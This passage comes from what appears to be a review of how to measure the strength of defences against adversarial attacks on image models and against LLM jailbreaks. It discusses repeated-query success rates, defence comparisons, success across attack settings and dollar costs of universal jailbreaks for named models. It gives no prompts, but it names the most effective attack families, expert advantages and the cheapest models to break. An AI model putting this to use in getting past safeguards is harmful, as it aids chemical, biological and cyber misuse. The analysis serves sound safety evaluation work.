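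| BIM, transfer | 12.5/255 | 14.0/255 | 1.1 | 70.3% | 70.2% |

The defence made the perturbation needed for a white-box BIM attack about 15 times as large. The undefended median is so small that rounding it affects this ratio, and the true factor could be anywhere from 12 to 20.

The gap in accuracy depends much more on the attack budget. With no attack, the undefended model is more accurate, at 92.6% compared with 87.3% for the defended model. At a budget of 8/255, the defended model leads by 48 points. At much larger budgets the gap closes, because iterative white-box attacks eventually reduce every model in the study to zero accuracy.

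The ranking of two defences can also change as the perturbation grows. Under white-box attack, a TRADES model was more accurate than the PGD-trained one at about 13/255 but less accurate at about 38/255. Dong and colleagues conclude that a comparison at one perturbation size cannot establish that one defence is better than another. That is correct in general, though a lead at 38/255 probably has little practical value because changes that large are easy to see.

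The transfer result's factor of 1.1 understates how much adversarial training helps, because the surrogate for both targets was the TRADES model. Fenaux and colleagues later found that defended surrogates are a poor choice against undefended targets. With a suitable surrogate for each target, an attacker would have needed a much smaller perturbation on the undefended model, so the factor would have been larger.

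NATTACK used only the target's class scores, yet it needed the same size of perturbation as BIM, which used the parameters. BIM took 20 steps at each perturbation budget it tried, while NATTACK could send up to 20,000 queries. Hiding the parameters therefore made the attack take more queries but not a larger perturbation, so comparing perturbations alone would not show the added work.

A defence has to be judged by the attack that needs the smallest perturbation. One defence in the study, RSE, adds random noise inside the network. White-box BIM, adapted to the noise, needed a median perturbation of only 4.6/255 against RSE, less than it needed against the model with ordinary adversarial training. NES needed 75/255, so RSE would look by far the strongest of the CIFAR-10 defences if judged by NES alone.

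### Repeated attempts on language models

Researchers now ask the same question about language models. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give harmful help it would normally refuse. Safeguards are a developer's defences against jailbreaks, such as training the model to refuse and filtering its answers. Text has no natural perturbation budget, so an attacker's effort is measured in attempts, computing and money. Nearly all of these models have had some training to refuse, so "undefended" usually means only that a model lacks a particular extra defence.

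Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, count an attack on a request as successful if any attempt within a fixed number of queries succeeds. As a control, they sent each of 100 harmful requests repeatedly without a jailbreak. The table gives the share of these requests that got a harmful answer at least once from three older models.

| Model | 5 queries | 15 queries | 36 queries | 80 queries |
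|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 58% | 83% | 94% | 98% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46% | 56% | 63% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 7% | 7% | 8% | 11% |

At five queries, the attack success rates on Vicuna and GPT-3.5 differ by 12 points. Reaching 90% takes between 15 and 36 queries per request on Vicuna and more than 80 on GPT-3.5, if it is possible there at all. If every attempt on GPT-3.5 had the same chance of success, a rate of 46% within five queries would rise to almost 100% within 80. The actual rate within 80 is 67%, which means that the attack succeeds quickly on some requests and fails almost every time on others, much as it does against Defence B. Vicuna is closer to Defence A.

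Scores at a single budget are still common. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, ranks 54 models by the chance that their safeguards break within one attempt. In the November 2026 results for requests about chemical weapons, that chance was 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If every attempt had the same, independent chance of success, an attacker would need about 18 attempts on average to break Gemini's safeguards and 71 to break GPT's. The GPT-3.5 figures show how unsafe that assumption is, and readers can't check it from a one-attempt score.

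### Harmfulness scores with and without a defence

In *AlcaTRAz*, Reš, Kaška and colleagues (2026) tested 33 language models with and without an added defence that inserts punctuation into each prompt before the model receives it. They used 1,120 harmful requests, both as written and in versions made with 22 attacks. Another language model scored the answers from 0 (no help) to 10 (a complete answer).

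The defence lowered the typical attack's median score by 3 points, though some medians fell much further, including one from 9 to 2. But the randomsearch attack family fell only from 10 to 8, and one of the weakest attacks had a median of 4 or less even without the defence. The ranges of scores with and without the defence therefore overlap widely, unlike those in the image survey by Fenaux and Kerschbaum. The best attack on the defended models scored at least twice as high as the worst attack on the undefended ones.

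Reš and colleagues also tested three existing defences. RA-LLM checks whether a prompt still works after random deletions, Goal Prioritization adds an instruction to put safety first, and Llama Guard filters prompts and answers. The last column of the table is calculated from the share of answers that scored 8 or more.

| Defence | Mean score, harmful requests | Answers scoring 8–10 | Mean score, ordinary questions | Attempts per answer scoring 8–10 |
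|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.65 | 49.8% | 8.62 | 2.0 |
| AlcaTRAz | 4.48 | 26.9% | 8.35 | 3.7 |
| RA-LLM | 5.52 | 52.7% | 8.28 | 1.9 |
| Goal Prioritization | 5.98 | 54.8% | 5.70 | 1.8 |
| Llama Guard | 1.30 | 6.0% | 1.10 | 16.7 |

Every defence improved the mean score. But RA-LLM and Goal Prioritization did not reduce the share of the most harmful answers, so an attacker who wants one such answer would need no more attempts than before. AlcaTRAz nearly halved that share, so the attacker would need almost twice as many attempts. Llama Guard raised the number about eightfold, but it did so by blocking almost everything, including ordinary questions. Reš and colleagues warn that the way they set up Llama Guard may have caused this.

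These averages assume an attacker who picks the attack, the model and the request at random. An attacker who knew to use randomsearch would do better. Its median score against AlcaTRAz was 8, so at least half of the answers it obtained scored 8 or more. Two attempts would therefore be enough on average to get such an answer, the same as for a randomly chosen attack with no defence.

A determined attacker might do even better, because all the attacks in the test were fixed in advance. Reš and colleagues did not try adaptive attacks and do not claim that their defence protects against them. They also used the same language model to guide the design of AlcaTRAz and to score the final test, which may have favoured their defence.

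### Success over many settings

Most jailbreak attacks have several settings, and papers often report the success rate for only one combination of them. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, argue that papers should also report the mean success rate over all the combinations tested and the union, which is the share of requests on which at least one combination succeeded. They tested two attacks, PAIR and bijection learning, on 100 harmful requests.

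| Attack | Target model | Settings | Mean | Best setting | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Mistral-7B | 9 | 39.7% | 69% | 88% |
| PAIR | Qwen3-0.6B | 9 | 51.6% | 75% | 93% |
| Bijection learning | Mistral-7B | 36 | 15.9% | 81% | 100% |
| Bijection learning | Qwen3-0.6B | 36 | 7.1% | 52% | 85% |
| Bijection learning | Llama-3.1-8B | 36 | 2.7% | 17% | 43% |

Maple and colleagues argue that different settings succeed on different requests, so an attacker who tries several will get further than one who uses only the best. This is their reply to the objection that only the best setting matters because a competent attacker will use it, though they agree that papers should report that setting.

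The union includes more successes than the best setting, but the additional ones can take far more attempts each. On Llama-3.1-8B, the best setting succeeded on 17 requests in 100 attempts, or about six attempts per success. To reach the union of 43, an attacker might need up to 35 more attempts on each of the other 83 requests. That is at most 2,905 attempts for 26 more successes, or about 112 each.

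Some of the gain may also come from repetition rather than variety. Luo and Han's success rate on Vicuna rose from 58% with 5 queries to 94% with 36, even though the requests stayed the same. Repeating the best setting 36 times would be a fair control.

The mean is harder to interpret because it depends on which settings the researchers include. Maple and colleagues propose a sensitivity measure,

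(best − mean) / best,

which is 0.84 for bijection learning on Llama-3.1-8B. But 24 of the 36 settings never succeeded on that model. Without them the mean rises to 8.1% and the measure falls to 0.52, while the best setting and the union stay the same. For a defender, the union is the more useful addition, as long as the paper also gives the number of attempts behind it.

The evidence covers only two attacks and three small models. Maple and colleagues left out the leading commercial models because testing so many settings on them would have cost too much.

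### A price in dollars

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) fixes the success rate and estimates the cost in dollars of reaching it. For the study, the nonprofit research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models in July 2026, looking for "universal" jailbreaks, which an attacker can reuse because they work on at least 75% of the harmful requests in a field. The five fields are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

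In general terms, the formula is

expected cost ≈ price per attempt × candidates tried before one works × attempts per candidate.

The price per attempt depends on the length of the text and what the developer charges. The number of candidates an attacker must try depends on how many in the pool work and how different those are. Ten versions of one idea help an attacker less than ten separate ideas, because a random search is less likely to find a single idea early.

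Timm and colleagues assume that the attacker saves money by trying each candidate on eight requests first, dropping it if it works on fewer than half, and otherwise continuing to a total of 103 to confirm that it is reliable. Suppose an attempt costs 5 cents, one candidate in 50 works, and a tenth of candidates pass the first screen. The attacker then makes 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts per candidate on average, and the expected cost is 50 × 17.5 × $0.05, or about $44. Without the screen, it would be about $258.

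The table gives the range of estimates over the fields in which the study found a universal jailbreak.

| Model | Attacker who screens candidates | Attacker who tests every candidate in full |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 to $206 | $719 to $954 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 to $581 | $1,900 to $6,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found, more than $14,200 | None found, more than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found, more than $14,200 | None found, more than $14,200 |

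The ranges for Grok and Gemini cover four fields. In biology, the study found no universal jailbreak of either model to use in the cost estimate, and the figure is also "more than $14,200".

FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), emphasises lower figures for Grok, $58 overall and $24 in its weakest field. These figures are the total spent on testing divided by the number of jailbreaks found. An attacker who needs only one jailbreak cannot spread the cost over dozens, so the table's estimates are closer to what a first success would cost.

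The assumptions affect the dollar amounts but not how the models rank by cost. When Timm and colleagues varied the length and strictness of the screen, the median estimate across the five fields ranged from $120 to $323 for Grok and from $285 to $979 for Gemini. Grok was always the cheapest to jailbreak, and Claude and GPT were always the most expensive.

### How firm the highest figure is

The $14,200 is a statistical lower bound, not an estimate of what a jailbreak of Claude or GPT would cost. If no candidate in a random sample works, one can be 95% confident that samples of that size contain fewer than about three working candidates on average. An attacker would then have to try at least about a third as many candidates as the researchers did to find one that works. If a test ten times as large also found none, the bound would be ten times higher, even though the safeguards were no stronger.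 The hundredfold difference FAR.AI reports between the weakest and strongest models therefore depends partly on the size of its test.

The bound also seems too high for an attacker who screens candidates. It is $14,200 with or without screening, but on a model where almost every candidate fails the screen, this attacker would make about 8 attempts per candidate instead of 103. The study's formula would then give a bound of roughly $1,100. That is still well above the highest estimate for Gemini, so the order of the models stays the same, but it is only about 11 times the lowest estimate for Grok.

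The leaderboard also does not measure how much safeguards add to an attacker's cost, because it compares different models and never tests one with its safeguards removed. A ratio like R(s) would be of little use here even if it could be measured. An attacker needs no jailbreak for a model without safeguards, so c₀ would be close to zero and almost any safeguard would give an enormous ratio. The absolute cost is more informative because readers can compare it with what a real attacker could afford.

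### What dollar estimates miss

The estimates cover only attacks built from a fixed set of 67 known techniques. Timm and colleagues deliberately left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, which are often more powerful. An adaptive attack might cost more per attempt but less overall, or succeed on a model where the search found no working attack. The figure of "more than $14,200" applies only to a random search through this set.

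The attacker's skill also matters a great deal. Of 1,000 randomly assembled candidates, 63 were universal in at least one field on Grok and 18 on Gemini. Of 500 assembled by experts, 385 were on Grok and 231 on Gemini. An expert would therefore need only one or two candidates on average, compared with 16 for a random search on Grok and 56 on Gemini. The dollar estimates leave out this advantage, the expert's time and the cost of developing FAR.AI's tools. Timm and colleagues accept that for attackers without those tools, the figures are useful for comparing models but not as actual prices.

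Scoring errors probably make the estimates of what an attacker must spend somewhat too high. In a sample of 600 answers that people checked, the automatic scorer missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks and wrongly counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. The study also did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate, so a jailbreak counted as successful may be less useful to an attacker than it seems.

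If a developer halves its price per query, the estimated cost of a jailbreak also halves, even though the model's security hasn't changed. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) avoids this by counting the computing operations an attack needs and plotting the risk of a harmful answer against them. Larger models took much more computing to attack with methods that use gradients, but hardly more with ready-made prompts, which need little computing. Within a single model, the computing needed varied up to fivefold between kinds of harm. An average would hide the kind that needs the least, which is the one an attacker with a choice would use.

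Any such figure also covers only the cost of finding a jailbreak for the first time. If the finder shares it, others can use it for the price of a query until the developer blocks it. The cost also doesn't measure how much damage a jailbreak could do. Ferreira (2026) reported in November, in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has proposed grading jailbreaks by how much capability they give the attacker, how widely they work and how easy they are to deploy. On that scale, a jailbreak that costs $100 to find but yields only what a library book contains would matter less than one that costs $10,000 and gives real help with a weapon.
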